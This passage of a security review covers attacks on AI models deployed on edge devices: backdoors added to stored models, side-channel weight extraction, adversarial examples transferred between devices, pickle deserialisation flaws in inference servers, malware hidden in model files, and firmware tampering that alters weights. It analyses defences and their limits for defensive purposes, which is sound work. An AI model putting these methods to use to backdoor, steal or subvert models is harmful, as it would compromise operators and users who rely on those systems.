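An attacker who can rewrite the stored model does not need to induce hardware faults. Li and colleagues (2021) used a technique called DeepPayload to add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a chosen trigger, to finished models without retraining them. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that 54 of 116 Android apps were vulnerable. This tampering affects only the device in the attacker's hands, unless the attacker can also get the altered model into the channel that updates other devices.

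### Countermeasures and their costs

Masking is the most thorough defence against side-channel attacks. The chip splits each secret number into random parts and works on the parts separately. It might handle a weight of 7 as 3 + 4 in one run and as −20 + 27 in the next, so a measurement of either part alone reveals nothing about the 7. Masking has to cover every step, including memory transfers and the functions between layers. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021, cited by Oesch and colleagues) reports an overhead of 4.7 to 5.4 times in area-delay, which is the chip area multiplied by the time a calculation takes. Masking also generally requires a specially designed chip, so it cannot help devices already in use.

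Shuffling, which adds less overhead, makes the chip perform its multiplications in a random order, so the attacker doesn't know which weight each moment in the recording belongs to. In a simple textbook case, spreading a calculation evenly over nine possible moments makes the signal at each one nine times weaker, so the attacker needs about 81 times as many recordings. But this gain disappears if the attacker can recover the order, and the circuitry that chooses the order has its own emissions. Oesch and colleagues point to two studies, *BlackJack* (2023) and a 2025 paper by Puškáč and colleagues, that recovered the order from such recordings. Both also proposed stronger forms of shuffling. Horvath and colleagues suggest shuffling as a defence for the Jetson boards, but Kurian and colleagues consider existing versions incompatible with graphics processors and TPUs, because those versions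 rely on the chip performing calculations one at a time.

*No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence for chips that cannot be redesigned. The developer trains several versions of each layer's weights, and the device picks one version of each layer at random for every inference. The researchers tested this on the Edge TPU with a standard leakage score, which compares recordings made with a fixed input and with random inputs. A score above 4.5 counts as a leak. In a small two-layer network, using two versions of each layer cut the second layer's peak score from 312 to 101. The first layer's score fell only from 155 to 152, because its emissions depend mainly on the input, which the method does not hide. Accuracy dropped by at most 1.3 percentage points across all tested models, but inference took 2.6 to 5.6 times as long. That slowdown would use up much of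 the time an operator saves by moving a model to the edge.

The reduction is also smaller than it looks, because the score grows with the square root of the number of recordings. An attacker can raise it from 101 back to 312 by making about 9.5 times as many. With eight versions, trained to differ as much as possible, most of the second layer scored below 4.5. However, that test used 20,000 recordings, and using 100,000, as in the earlier test, would more than double the scores. Horvath and colleagues used up to 20 million recordings on the Jetson Nano. Kurian and colleagues measured leakage but did not test whether an extraction attack would fail.

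#### Re-randomising the weights

Oesch and colleagues discuss a related method that needs no extra training, and which also appears in a 2024 patent application by the chipmaker NXP. It works for networks that use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take two neurons with inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂:

*h*₁ = ReLU(2*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(−*x*₁ + 3*x*₂), output = 5*h*₁ − 2*h*₂

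If *x*₁ is 3 and *x*₂ is 2, the neurons give 4 and 3, and the output is 14. Now swap the neurons, double the input weights of the one that has moved to first place, and halve those of the other. To compensate, halve the first neuron's output weight and double the second's:

*k*₁ = ReLU(−2*x*₁ + 6*x*₂), *k*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂), output = −*k*₁ + 10*k*₂

The neurons now give 6 and 2, and the output is still 14. Every stored weight has changed, but the output is the same for any input, because multiplying by a positive number before ReLU has the same effect as multiplying after it. For a whole layer with weights *W* and biases *b*, followed by a layer with weights *V*, the new values are *DPW*, *DPb* and *VP*ᵀ*D*⁻¹, where *P* reorders the neurons and *D* multiplies each by a positive number. A device could make this change every time it starts, or before every inference, to stop an attacker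 from averaging many recordings of the same numbers.

The method has serious limits:

- The model gives the same answers as before, so an input that fooled it still does, and an attacker can still imitate it by collecting its answers. Anyone who recovers a complete set of the changed weights also has a fully working model.
- The weights that feed a neuron keep their signs and proportions. In the example, 2 and −1 become 1 and −0.5.
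- If the weights change only at start-up, a thief can simply leave the device running. On the Jetson Orin Nano, 300,000 recordings were enough for an average weight, and collecting as many as 3 million took a day.
- The two versions match exactly only in exact arithmetic. Rounding in 8-bit models can break the match, and the rescaling does not work with several common alternatives to ReLU.
- The file's hash changes along with the weights, so an ordinary integrity check would reject the device's own model.

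Some chips erase their keys in response to tampering. Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker could trigger the erasure to disable a satellite or a heart monitor.

### Where the research is, and how often theft may happen

The systematic review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues covers 71 works, of which 17 are on attacks, 44 are on defences, and the remaining ten appear to be earlier surveys.

| Type of attack | Attack papers | Defence papers |
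|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs that fool the model (adversarial) | 6 | 0 |
| Theft of the model or other intellectual property | 4 | 27 |
| Exposure of private data | 2 | 10 |
| Physical and side-channel attacks | 2 | 3 |
| Tampering with the model or its inputs (integrity) | 2 | 3 |
| Exhausting the device (availability) | 1 | 0 |

(The defence figures add up to 43, one fewer than the stated total.) The availability paper describes an attack that increased phones' battery consumption by 14 to 21% without reducing the model's accuracy.

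Defences may exist despite the zeros, because the search required phrases such as "on-device inference" or "TinyML". It would therefore miss general work on making models resistant to altered inputs, much of which could apply to edge devices. The search also missed *TPUXtract* and *BarraCUDA*, two well-known attacks published before the December 2025 cut-off, so neither is among the review's 17 attack papers. The review does support the narrower conclusion that researchers who design protection specifically for on-device models have mostly tried to stop people from copying them.

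None of these experiments measures how often thieves attack edge devices. The researchers chose the hardware, usually knew what was running on it, and could repeat a measurement until it worked. Nayan and colleagues found that extraction through memory and side channels often failed on real apps after working on test systems. A thief who can copy the model file has little reason to spend ten days recording the device's emissions, so side-channel attacks matter mainly for products that already protect their storage and software well.

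For secrecy, though, how often devices are stolen may matter less than what one successful extraction costs the attacker. Even if *p* is tiny, someone who wants the weights inside a camera on general sale can buy the camera. If every unit holds the same model, they need to succeed only once. The maker's protection then depends on whether extraction costs more than the model is worth to the attacker, including its value for attacking other people's units.

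## Experiments that use one device's model against the others

One compromised model can affect a whole region in three ways. An attacker can study the copy on one device and use what they learn against the rest. They can get a tampered model into the channel that updates every device. Or every copy can contain the same fault, which shows up everywhere at once, with or without an attacker. Researchers call the first of these a cross-node attack, and their experiments mostly use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model.

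An attacker can fool the other devices without breaking into them, by showing them an input that worked on the attacker's own copy of the model. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driver who tests altered road signs on their own car, perhaps 10,000 times, and then leaves the one that works where a stranger's car will pass it. The attacker has unlimited attempts on their own copy but only one or a few on the victim's.

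### Why an attack on one copy works on another

A model's weights and input fully determine its answer, unless the model deliberately uses randomness. Two identical copies therefore make the same mistake on the same altered image, apart from rare rounding differences between chips.

A simple example shows why attacks also work on copies that are only similar. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 pixel values by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results and answers "stop sign" if the total is positive. A photograph scores 1. The attacker changes every pixel by 0.02, always in the direction that lowers the score. No single change is noticeable, but together they lower the score by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 2, from 1 to −1. Suppose a second model's weights have the opposite sign for 20% of the pixels. On that model, 800 of the changes lower the score and 200 raise it, for a net drop of 1.2.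 If the photograph scored 1 on this model too, the attack still works. With 30% of the signs reversed, the drop is only 0.8 and the attack fails, unless the attacker makes each change larger.

Models that learn the same task from the same data tend to be sensitive to the same changes in their input, even if their training started from different random numbers. How often an attack on one model also works on another depends heavily on the attack. Zhang and colleagues trained ten copies of an image classifier separately. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, between 5.5% and 27% of the examples that fooled one copy also fooled another, depending on the attack. In a 2026 experiment by a different group, attacks fooled separately trained copies 56% to 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues used attacks that change an image just enough to flip the first model's answer, while the 2026 attacks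 were allowed a fixed amount of change, which probably explains much of the difference.

Compression changes a model less than retraining does, so the same reasoning applies to the small versions that run on edge devices. In *EI-MTD*, Qian, Shao and colleagues (2020) cite earlier findings that small models are easier targets for attacks built on other models. An attacker can also exploit the differences between a compressed model and its original. *A Tale of Two Models* (2022) describes DIVA, an attack that fools the compressed model on a device while barely affecting the original on the server. An engineer who replays the suspicious image on the server sees a correct answer, which makes the fault harder to find. The attack still worked when the attacker had only the compressed model.

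### Ordinary defences once one device is open

Two papers from October 2026 study cross-node attacks directly and propose defences. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called VeilNN, and *Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents one called BMO. Yuyang Zhang, the lead author of both, is not the Zhang of the Singapore study. All four people who wrote the VeilNN paper also worked on BMO, so neither paper independently confirms the other.

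Both papers assume that a company trains one model and ships the same copy to every user inside an app. The attacker extracts the weights from the app, along with any defence built into the model, and uses that copy to build adversarial examples. The attacker then tries these on other people's devices, without being able to inspect the models there. Both papers report a defence rate, which is the percentage of these attacks that fail.

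Most existing defences failed. Adversarial training, which teaches a model the right answers for altered images, had a defence rate of 0% in both papers. That may partly reflect how the researchers counted. Adversarial training is meant to reduce the number of altered images that fool each copy of the model. If the researchers counted only images that had already fooled the captured copy, identical copies would score 0% however rare such images were.

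Adding randomness inside the model did little better. In the VeilNN experiments, it stopped at most 5.19% of attacks, and only 0.78% when the attacker could try ten times. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker with the model can work out its average behaviour and attack that. The only older defence that helped much was training a separate model for each device, which stopped 44% of attacks at the lowest strength and 30% at the highest. Training that many models would be very expensive for an app with millions of users.

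### Giving each device a different model

Qian and colleagues had already combined varied models with random switching in 2020. Their system, EI-MTD, uses a large model in a data centre to train several small ones, and the training penalises small models that are sensitive to the same input changes. The system then randomly picks a model to answer each request. It sets the odds with a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a random mix of choices and an attacker of uncertain type picks the best response. Qian and colleagues report a gain in accuracy of about 43% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, under the strongest attack they tried. They assumed, however, that attackers could only query the models, not read their weights. Switching also needs several models that can answer the same request, which an offline camera may not have.

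VeilNN and BMO instead start from one finished model and alter it separately for each user, without retraining.

#### How VeilNN changes the model

VeilNN first adds neurons whose effects cancel. For example, it could add two neurons that always produce the same number as each other, and have the next layer multiply one by 3 and the other by −3. It also rearranges the layers by splitting one into parallel parts, merging unrelated ones or inserting extra layers that together do nothing. These steps hide the original design but, like re-randomising the weights, they cannot stop an adversarial example on their own. The protection must come from a further step, in which VeilNN slightly changes the weights.

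Zhang and colleagues support this step with a calculation for a single linear layer. They write the layer as *W* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where *V*ᵀ rotates the input, Σ stretches it by a different factor along each axis, called a singular value, and *U* rotates the result. Each device gets its own singular values, each within a fraction ε of the original. According to the paper, the chance that an attack built on one device works on another is at most κ cos θ. The constant κ depends on the task, and cos θ measures how similar the two devices' sets of singular values are, reaching 1 when they are proportional.

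This bound cannot explain the protection that the researchers measured. The smallest possible value of cos θ is (1 − ε²)/(1 + ε²). If the values change by at most 10%, that is 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98. Two devices reach this minimum if the original values are 1 and 1, one device has 1.1 and 0.9, and the other has 0.9 and 1.1:

cos θ = (1.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1.1) / (1.1² + 0.9²) = 1.98 / 2.02 ≈ 0.98

Changes of this size lower the bound by at most 2%, but in the experiments about half of the attacks failed. Halving the bound would require changing the values by up to 58%, but the calculation assumes that ε is far below 1. The rotations are also the same on every device, so the input direction that the layer amplifies most stays the same unless the noise changes which singular value is largest. The measured protection probably comes from larger changes, spread over many layers with nonlinear steps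 between them, so the case for VeilNN depends on its experiments.

#### How BMO changes the model

BMO treats the weights entering each neuron as an arrow, keeping its length and adding random noise to its direction. For example, weights of 3 and 4 have length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). If the noise turns 0.8 into 0.6, BMO rescales the new direction from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.71, 0.71), and the weights become about 3.54 and 3.54.

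The aim is to move the model's decision boundary, the dividing line between inputs that get different answers. Most ordinary images lie far from this line, so a modest shift doesn't affect them. Many adversarial examples lie just across it, so the shift may put them back on the correct side. Zhang and colleagues found that changing only the largest 10% of the direction values cut the success rate of one simple attack from 100% to 51%, and changing all the values cut it to about 32%.

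#### What the two methods achieved

Both papers tested four kinds of image classifier: a simple fully connected network, AlexNet, ResNet and a vision transformer. Each paper used five attacks, and four were the same in both. FGSM changes all pixels in one step, and PGD does so in many small steps. C&W searches for a very small change that makes the model misclassify the image, and HSJA uses only the model's answers. The fifth attack was Ghost for VeilNN and MI-FGSM for BMO. Both of these attacks are designed to carry over between models.

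| | VeilNN | BMO |
|---|---|---|
| Average defence rate | 49.19% | 68.68% |
| What counts as a successful attack | Any wrong answer | Only the wrong answer that the attacker chose |
| Best rival in the same paper | Separate training, 30% to 44% (VeilNN: 35% to 57% in the same test) | 22.32% |
| Loss of ordinary accuracy | 3.29% on average | 1.08 percentage points |
| Defence rate if the attacker has the original model | About 20% | 46% at most |

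The two averages are not comparable. If an attacker wants a BMO device to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit and it sees a tree instead, the BMO paper counts this as a successful defence, even though the car still misses the stop sign. BMO's advantage over VeilNN may therefore come partly or entirely from the easier test. The BMO comparison also left out separate training, so its 22.32% figure is for a different baseline. VeilNN beat separate training by 13 points against weak attacks but only 5 points against strong ones, though it needs far fewer resources.

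BMO's average may also overstate how well it works on realistic images. The accuracy figures imply that the original model was right 98.62% of the time, typical for handwritten digits but far above what these classifiers achieve on ImageNet. In extra tests with a stronger attack, APGD, Zhang and colleagues report defence rates of 62% to 90% on digits but only 39% to 62% on ImageNet, depending on the model. They allowed these models to lose up to 3.5 points of accuracy.

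BMO's protection mostly survived quantization, which cuts the number of bits per weight. The average defence rate afterwards was 59.63%, and at moderate noise levels the quantized model scored 3 to 6 points below the unquantized one. But the researchers tested only 16-bit weights, not the 8-bit ones common on edge devices.

Even a defence rate of 50% leaves the attacker a good chance if they can try several images. In all these experiments, the attacks altered the pixels directly. Someone who can change only what a camera sees needs an attack that still works when the distance, angle and light change, which is harder with or without VeilNN.

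### When the edge holds only part of the model

Some systems split a model between the device and the cloud. The device runs the first layers and sends the intermediate results to the cloud, which runs the rest. A thief who opens the device gets only part of the weights, but Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues showed in their 2026 journal article *Edge-Only Universal Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Learning* that those weights can be enough to make the whole model fail.

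The attacker controls the edge part of the model but never sees the cloud part or its answers. They collect 50 images of one kind of object, such as a tench (a fish), and 1,000 images of other things. They train a small classifier on the edge layers' output to separate the two groups, then search for a single faint pattern that makes those layers' output for any image more like their output for a tench. The pattern changes each pixel by at most 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

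The study's 2024 preprint gives results for ImageNet models that normally classify more than 70% of images correctly. An attacker who knew only the first quarter of the main layers cut ResNet50's accuracy to 33% and MobileNetV2's to 12%. An attacker who knew all of the main layers cut them to 22% and 10%. The results also depended on the chosen object, and a warthog worked less well than a tench.

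The attacker could rarely choose which wrong answer the model gave. Patterns built on the early layers almost never made the cloud part answer "tench", and instead pushed many images towards some other class. By BMO's way of counting, nearly all of these attacks would have failed, even though they made the model almost useless.

An attacker may not need the edge model's weights. In *Exploiting edge features for transferable adversarial attacks in distributed machine learning*, Rossolini, Brau and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute model on the intermediate values that the device sends to the cloud. Attacks built on that substitute carried over to the real system much better than attacks built without the intercepted data.

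In another arrangement, the device has a complete small model and sends an image to a larger cloud model only when the small model's confidence is low. *GateDrain* (2026) describes altered images that lower that confidence, which sends more images to the cloud. In the test system, the edge model took 1.3 milliseconds per image and the cloud model took 27.4. If 10% of ordinary images go to the cloud, an attacker whose images all go there uses ten times as much cloud time per request as an ordinary user, without sending more requests. The attacker can prepare one pattern in advance and reuse it on every image. The attack could slow the service for every device that relies on the same cloud model, even devices whose own models the attacker has never studied.

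### What happens when the attacker captures more devices

Oesch and colleagues at Oak Ridge mention VeilNN and BMO as related work and set out what a convincing test of per-device models would need. Models with different weights can still share weaknesses, so researchers should build attacks from the models on one or several devices and measure their success on devices the attacker has not seen. They should also report how the result changes with the number of captured devices, because the benefit of per-device models probably shrinks as that number grows.

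A simple calculation suggests that BMO is vulnerable to an attacker who averages the weights from several devices. Each device has the original weights plus its own random noise, so averaging *n* copies shrinks the noise by a factor of roughly √*n*. With 25 copies, the noise would fall to about a fifth, leaving the attacker with something close to the original model. BMO stops fewer than half of attacks when the attacker has the original. If the model comes in a free app, the attacker may be able to get 25 copies by downloading the app 25 times. VeilNN's rearranged layers are meant to make such averaging harder.

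The Singapore group has measured how extra copies affect a different defence. Their 2021 method adds a small secret component to each buyer's model that creates false targets for attackers searching for adversarial examples. With the better of their two versions, only 0.5% to 9.2% of the examples that fooled one captured copy also worked on another buyer's copy. The method needed 2 kilobytes of extra storage per copy, while training a new model took about an hour of computing. But the success rate rose steadily as attackers pooled more copies. In *Adaptive Attractors*, Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023) then varied the strength of the false targets from one input to another. Under the same pooled attack, the success rate levelled off at about 15%, even with forty copies. Under a second attack, which they could run with at most ten copies, it was unclear whether the rate would level off.

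These results are encouraging, but the basic defence assumes that buyers see only their model's answers. The secret component is separate from the classifier, and the system adds their outputs together. An attacker who can read the whole model, as in the VeilNN and BMO experiments, might remove the secret component. The Singapore researchers suggest keeping the model in protected hardware, so their defence works best on devices that are already hard to open.

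A fleet of different models also takes more work to run. Oesch and colleagues note that the operator has to produce, test and update every version. If an operator had a different model at each of 200 sites, each might fail on different inputs, and testing one would not fully cover the others. Each model also has to be resistant enough on its own, because diversity does not protect against an attack tailored to the device the attacker holds.

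Diversity cannot make up for a shared signing key or a common firmware bug either.

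## Flaws and exposure in the software that serves models

An operator who gives every site a different model will usually still run them all with the same inference server software. An attacker who takes over that software can copy the model, replace it or read incoming requests without having to fool the model. Since 2024, security researchers have found a series of flaws that could allow this. They have also scanned the internet for servers that anyone can reach, and set up decoys to see who attacks. Most of this work comes from companies that sell security products and gain from alarming results, so it matters how they counted.

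### One flaw in several inference servers

In November 2025, Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks, described a flaw it calls ShadowMQ. A large inference server divides its work among several processes, often on different machines, which send each other messages. Some servers sent these messages in pickle, a Python format for storing and sending data. Unpacking a pickle message can run whatever code the sender put in it. This does little harm when a program unpacks only its own messages, but these servers unpacked messages from the network without checking who had sent them, a type of flaw called unsafe deserialisation. Anyone who could connect to the right port could take control of the machine.

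Oligo found the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. It later found nearly the same code in five other projects, because developers had copied it from one to the next. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a popular inference server, begins "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server contains code from both.

| Software | Developer | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Meta | Fixed in October 2024 by replacing pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data |
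| vLLM | Open-source project | Fixed in May 2025 by making a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| TensorRT-LLM | NVIDIA | Fixed in May 2025 by requiring proof that the sender holds a secret key |
| Max Server | Modular | Fixed in June 2025 by replacing pickle with another data format |
| SGLang | Open-source project | Incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve | Microsoft (research software) | No fix |

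Replacing pickle is the stronger fix because it removes the danger no matter who sends the message. NVIDIA's secret key keeps strangers out, but it would not stop an intruder on a machine that already holds the key. Using the same key at every site would also create another component that all the sites share.

ShadowMQ also weakens the case for running two kinds of inference server in the hope that they will not fail together. In the earlier example, with independent risks of 1% each, the chance of losing every site was 0.01%. If half of each system's risk comes from code that both have copied, that chance rises fiftyfold, to about 0.5%. Servers with different names and developers can still share flaws, so an operator would have to compare where their code came from.

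It is unclear how many servers were open to attack. Oligo found thousands of connections on the public internet that used ZeroMQ, the messaging library involved, and some clearly belonged to working inference servers. But many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, and Oligo's search did not show which programs unpacked pickle messages. Oligo demonstrated takeovers of TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but did not report any by criminals. At a well-run edge site, these internal connections should be unreachable from outside. The flaw would then mainly help an intruder who already controls one machine take over others there.

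### The engine under most local AI

Many programs for running models on one's own hardware use the same open-source engine, llama.cpp. They include LM Studio, Jan, GPT4All and Ollama, which is free and makes a language model available to other software on the same machine or network. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) describes ten flaws in llama.cpp. Tokarev and Itach, researchers from the security company Cyera, presented them in August at DEF CON, a hacker conference.

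The engine's programmers work in C and C++, languages that leave them to reserve and release memory by hand. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, names three classes of mistake among the ten flaws:

- Use after free: the program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, by which time something else may be stored there.
- Out-of-bounds access: the program reads or writes beyond the memory it has reserved.
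- Integer overflow: a number becomes too large for its storage space and wraps round to a small one, so that the program may reserve too little memory.

The two most serious flaws have a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. Both are use-after-free flaws, in which the engine's web server keeps using memory it has released. The server requires no password by default. The flaws matter only if the operator has turned on an option that unloads an idle model to free memory, but small edge sites with uneven traffic have good reason to use it. The researchers could influence what ended up in the released memory, and Cyera's *Local AI Security Fragility* presents this as a step towards controlling the machine. They got further on Android, where they ran their own code inside an app, with the app's permissions. That flaw was in a sample program that dozens of other projects had copied.

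On 1 June 2026, five of the ten flaws were still unpatched, including the two most serious. According to Cyera, several of its reports ended without a fix and the formal process for numbering the flaws stalled for months, so it asked another company, VulnCheck, to catalogue them and published its own patches. At least one other report also went unanswered. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) lists a separate unsafe deserialisation flaw in llama.cpp from August and notes that the project's system closed the report automatically for inactivity.

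ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describes a later flaw, an out-of-bounds write with a severity score of 9.3, in an optional component that spreads a model over several machines. It lists no known attacks. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the project's developers released a corrected version on 24 November, two days before VulnCheck disclosed the flaw.

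Keeping up with such a project is hard for a fleet operator who tests each version before installing it. Cyera's check in June used build 9,445 of llama.cpp, and the November fix came in build 12,658, an average of about 18 new builds a day. The November flaw affects only builds from 11,450 onwards, which at that rate date from about mid-September. An operator who stayed on the June build would have avoided the new flaw but kept five old ones, unless they applied Cyera's patches themselves.

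Ollama itself has had serious flaws. *Bleeding Llama* describes an out-of-bounds read, with a severity score of 9.1, that outsiders could exploit without a password. Cyera disclosed it in early 2026, and Ollama fixed it in version 0.17.1.

A model file can also carry malware without exploiting any flaw in the engine. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Five were malicious. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times, though some of those downloads may have infected nobody. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a remote-control program for Windows at the end of the model file. The attacker later changed the chat template, the part of the file that formats each prompt, so that the model would print a command for unpacking the malware.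 A person or another program then had to run that command. An operator who recorded the hash of the first version would have noticed the later change, but the first version already contained the malware.

### Firmware beneath the model

Almost every business server contains a second, smaller computer called a baseboard management controller. It has its own firmware (the built-in software that runs a piece of hardware), operating system and network address, as TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) explains. Administrators can use it to restart or repair the server remotely, even when the main operating system has failed, which is especially useful at an edge site with no staff.

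NVIDIA warns that these controllers often run outside the usual security monitoring, and that an attacker who compromises one gains a lasting foothold in every system it controls. Reinstalling the server's operating system does not replace the controller's firmware. In August 2026, TechSpot reported that flaws in the controllers of thousands of server motherboards could give attackers control at the hardware level.

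In October 2026, NVIDIA and the firmware-security company Eclypsium showed how such an attack could reach the model. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes a demonstration in which compromised infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports that compromising any one hardware component could let an attacker change the weights. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that chatbots on hacked hardware could give users faulty and dangerous answers.

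Checking a model's signature when loading the file would not detect a change made later in memory. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes a University of Toronto attack on graphics processors in which one flipped bit cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. An operator would soon notice a drop that large, but wrong answers on a few chosen subjects would be much harder to spot.

A demonstration cannot show how often attackers do this, and Eclypsium sells protection against it. The risk to an edge fleet depends heavily on how the operator reaches the controllers. If one central network and one set of passwords give access to the controllers at every site, that network and those passwords are a shared component as powerful as the control plane, and *r* depends on them too.

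### How many servers are exposed

Ollama normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to the whole internet. On one day in September 2025, the internet-scanning company Censys found Ollama on 21,100 hosts, meaning machines with a public internet address. More than half were in a single Amazon network. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) concludes that many of those Amazon hosts were honeypots, decoy servers that security teams set up to attract attackers, because they offered unusually many services. Over 70% of them offered 49 or more at once, while no host at Hetzner, the next-largest provider, offered more than 26. Removing every host with more than 45 services left about 10,600. Censys then sent two harmless questions to the models on the remaining hosts and got an answer to at least one from about 1,500 hosts.

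SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, reports 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. That is more than eight times the one-day figure, mainly because it covers 293 days. The total counts each host equally, however long it was open. The scanners saw 36% of the hosts only once. A persistent core of about 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and produced 76% of the observations.

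The two counts are consistent if the scanners recorded each reachable host about once a day. The 7.23 million observations in the long scan come to about 24,700 a day, which is close to the one-day count. The long total may also count some machines several times, since home internet providers often change their customers' addresses. SentinelLABS does not mention removing decoys.

A more recent count, from the little-known site longform.social, used two scanning services and found 25,000 to 30,000 exposed Ollama servers on 11 May 2026. *Bleeding Llama* gives a figure of roughly 300,000, which none of these scans supports.

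| Count | Period | Ollama hosts |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS, every host seen | 293 days | 175,108 |
| SentinelLABS, seen more than 100 times | 293 days | About 23,000 |
| longform.social | 11 May 2026 | 25,000 to 30,000 |
| Censys, all hosts | One day in September 2025 | 21,100 |
| Censys, likely decoys removed | The same day | 10,600 |
| Censys, answered a question | Shortly afterwards | 1,500 |

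None of these figures counts compromised servers. A server is exposed if a stranger can connect to it, and compromised if an attacker has run code on it, stolen data from it or changed something. A scan from outside usually cannot show whether a server has been compromised, and about six in seven of the hosts that Censys queried did not answer at all. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* advises defenders to treat any AI server that is on the internet without a password as already compromised. That is sensible when deciding whether to replace the keys on such a machine, but the number of such servers would be a poor measure of how many have been compromised.

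Even when the software has no flaw, anyone who finds an open server with a working model can use it without paying, while the owner pays for the electricity. SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 capable hosts that were available 87% of the time on average, which would make them dependable enough for a spammer to use.

SentinelLABS considers tool use the most serious risk. Over 48% of the hosts advertised it, meaning that their models can output requests to run outside software, for example to search files or call another service. An attacker who can prompt such a model may be able to use it to act on systems they cannot reach directly. However, another program has to carry out the requests, and Ollama's tool-use label does not show whether one is connected. The share of hosts that could act on other systems is therefore probably well below 48%.

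### How uniform the exposed servers are

The same scan is the best available measurement of how similar deployed models are, which matters for the monoculture argument. The Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 model families ranked first, second and third however SentinelLABS weighted the data. Llama and Qwen2 appeared together on 40,694 hosts. Compression was even more uniform. The Q4_K_M format, which stores most weights in about 4 bits, appeared on 48% of hosts. Of all the model versions the scan found, compressed or uncompressed, 72% used a 4-bit format and 19% were 16-bit.

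SentinelLABS warns that a flaw in the way such models handle certain inputs could affect a large part of these hosts at the same moment. The size of that part depends on where the flaw is:

- A flaw in the code that unpacks Q4_K_M weights could affect up to 48% of the hosts, or about 5,000 of the 10,600 that remained in the one-day count, if the share was the same that day.
- An adversarial input would reach fewer hosts than that, because two hosts can share a compression format and run unrelated models.
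- A flaw in Ollama or llama.cpp could affect nearly all of them, apart from those with a corrected version, because the scanners looked only for Ollama.

The last point also means that the scan cannot show how uniform AI servers are in general, because a scan of only one brand will find that brand's flaws on every server.

Most of the scanned hosts appear to belong to individuals and small firms, so the results apply only partly to a telecom company's edge sites. SentinelLABS traced 56% of the hosts to fixed-line telecom networks, but that category includes ordinary home connections, so telecom companies do not necessarily run these servers. When SentinelLABS grouped the hosts differently, 32% were on large cloud providers and 32% were on home or telecom networks. It could not classify 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method.

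The operator of a managed fleet is much less likely to leave a model open by accident and has staff who can install patches, so the exposure counts can't be used to estimate *p* for such a fleet. The software flaws are more applicable, since professional operators use some of the same software. According to Oligo, SGLang's own list of adopters includes Oracle Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon's cloud service. A managed fleet is also probably more uniform than the systems in the scan, because one operator chooses the model, format and server for every site.

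### What decoy servers have recorded

Decoys can show what attackers do once they find an open server. GreyNoise, a company that studies internet scanning, recorded 91,403 sessions on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. It calls them attack sessions, but 80,469 of them (88%) came from two internet addresses over eleven days. The messages from these addresses were harmless. The most common was "hi", and others asked questions such as how many states there are in the United States. They were written in formats suited to more than 73 models.

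GreyNoise thinks the sender was looking for badly configured servers that pass requests on to paid AI services. It believes a professional attacker ran the campaign, because the same two addresses had already tried to exploit more than 200 other flaws. A second campaign, from 62 addresses in 27 countries, tried to make the decoys send requests to outside addresses, an attack called server-side request forgery. GreyNoise thinks security researchers or bug bounty hunters were probably responsible for that one. The number of sessions is therefore a poor guide to how many attackers there are or how much harm they intend.

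Other decoys have recorded actual break-ins. Wiz, a cloud-security company, ran decoys for 90 days and published its results in August 2026. Attackers installed cryptocurrency miners, and some took keys from the memory of LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many AI services. Those attackers knew the software well enough to look for a key that was not stored in any file. LiteLLM keeps the keys to all of those services, so one break-in can give an attacker access to many accounts. Wiz mostly describes break-ins to gateways and tools for building AI agents, and says far less about the servers that run models. An edge operator who puts a gateway in front of many sites should therefore guard it as a component that all of them share.

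Intruders also use hijacked model servers to attack others. In June 2026, Sysdig, another cloud-security company, watched someone run an AI hacking tool on a model server that did not belong to them. The first session lasted about eight and a half hours, and Sysdig saw the same tool again two days later. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* reports similar attempts on the company's own decoys, including one in which the attacker aimed the tool at a live website. A hijacked edge site can therefore harm outsiders even if the attacker never reaches the control plane.

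Zenity Labs reports that attacks on its decoys began almost immediately, so an unguarded server is unlikely to go unnoticed for long. Because decoys are open on purpose, they cannot measure how often attackers get into guarded sites.

### How quickly attackers use a new flaw

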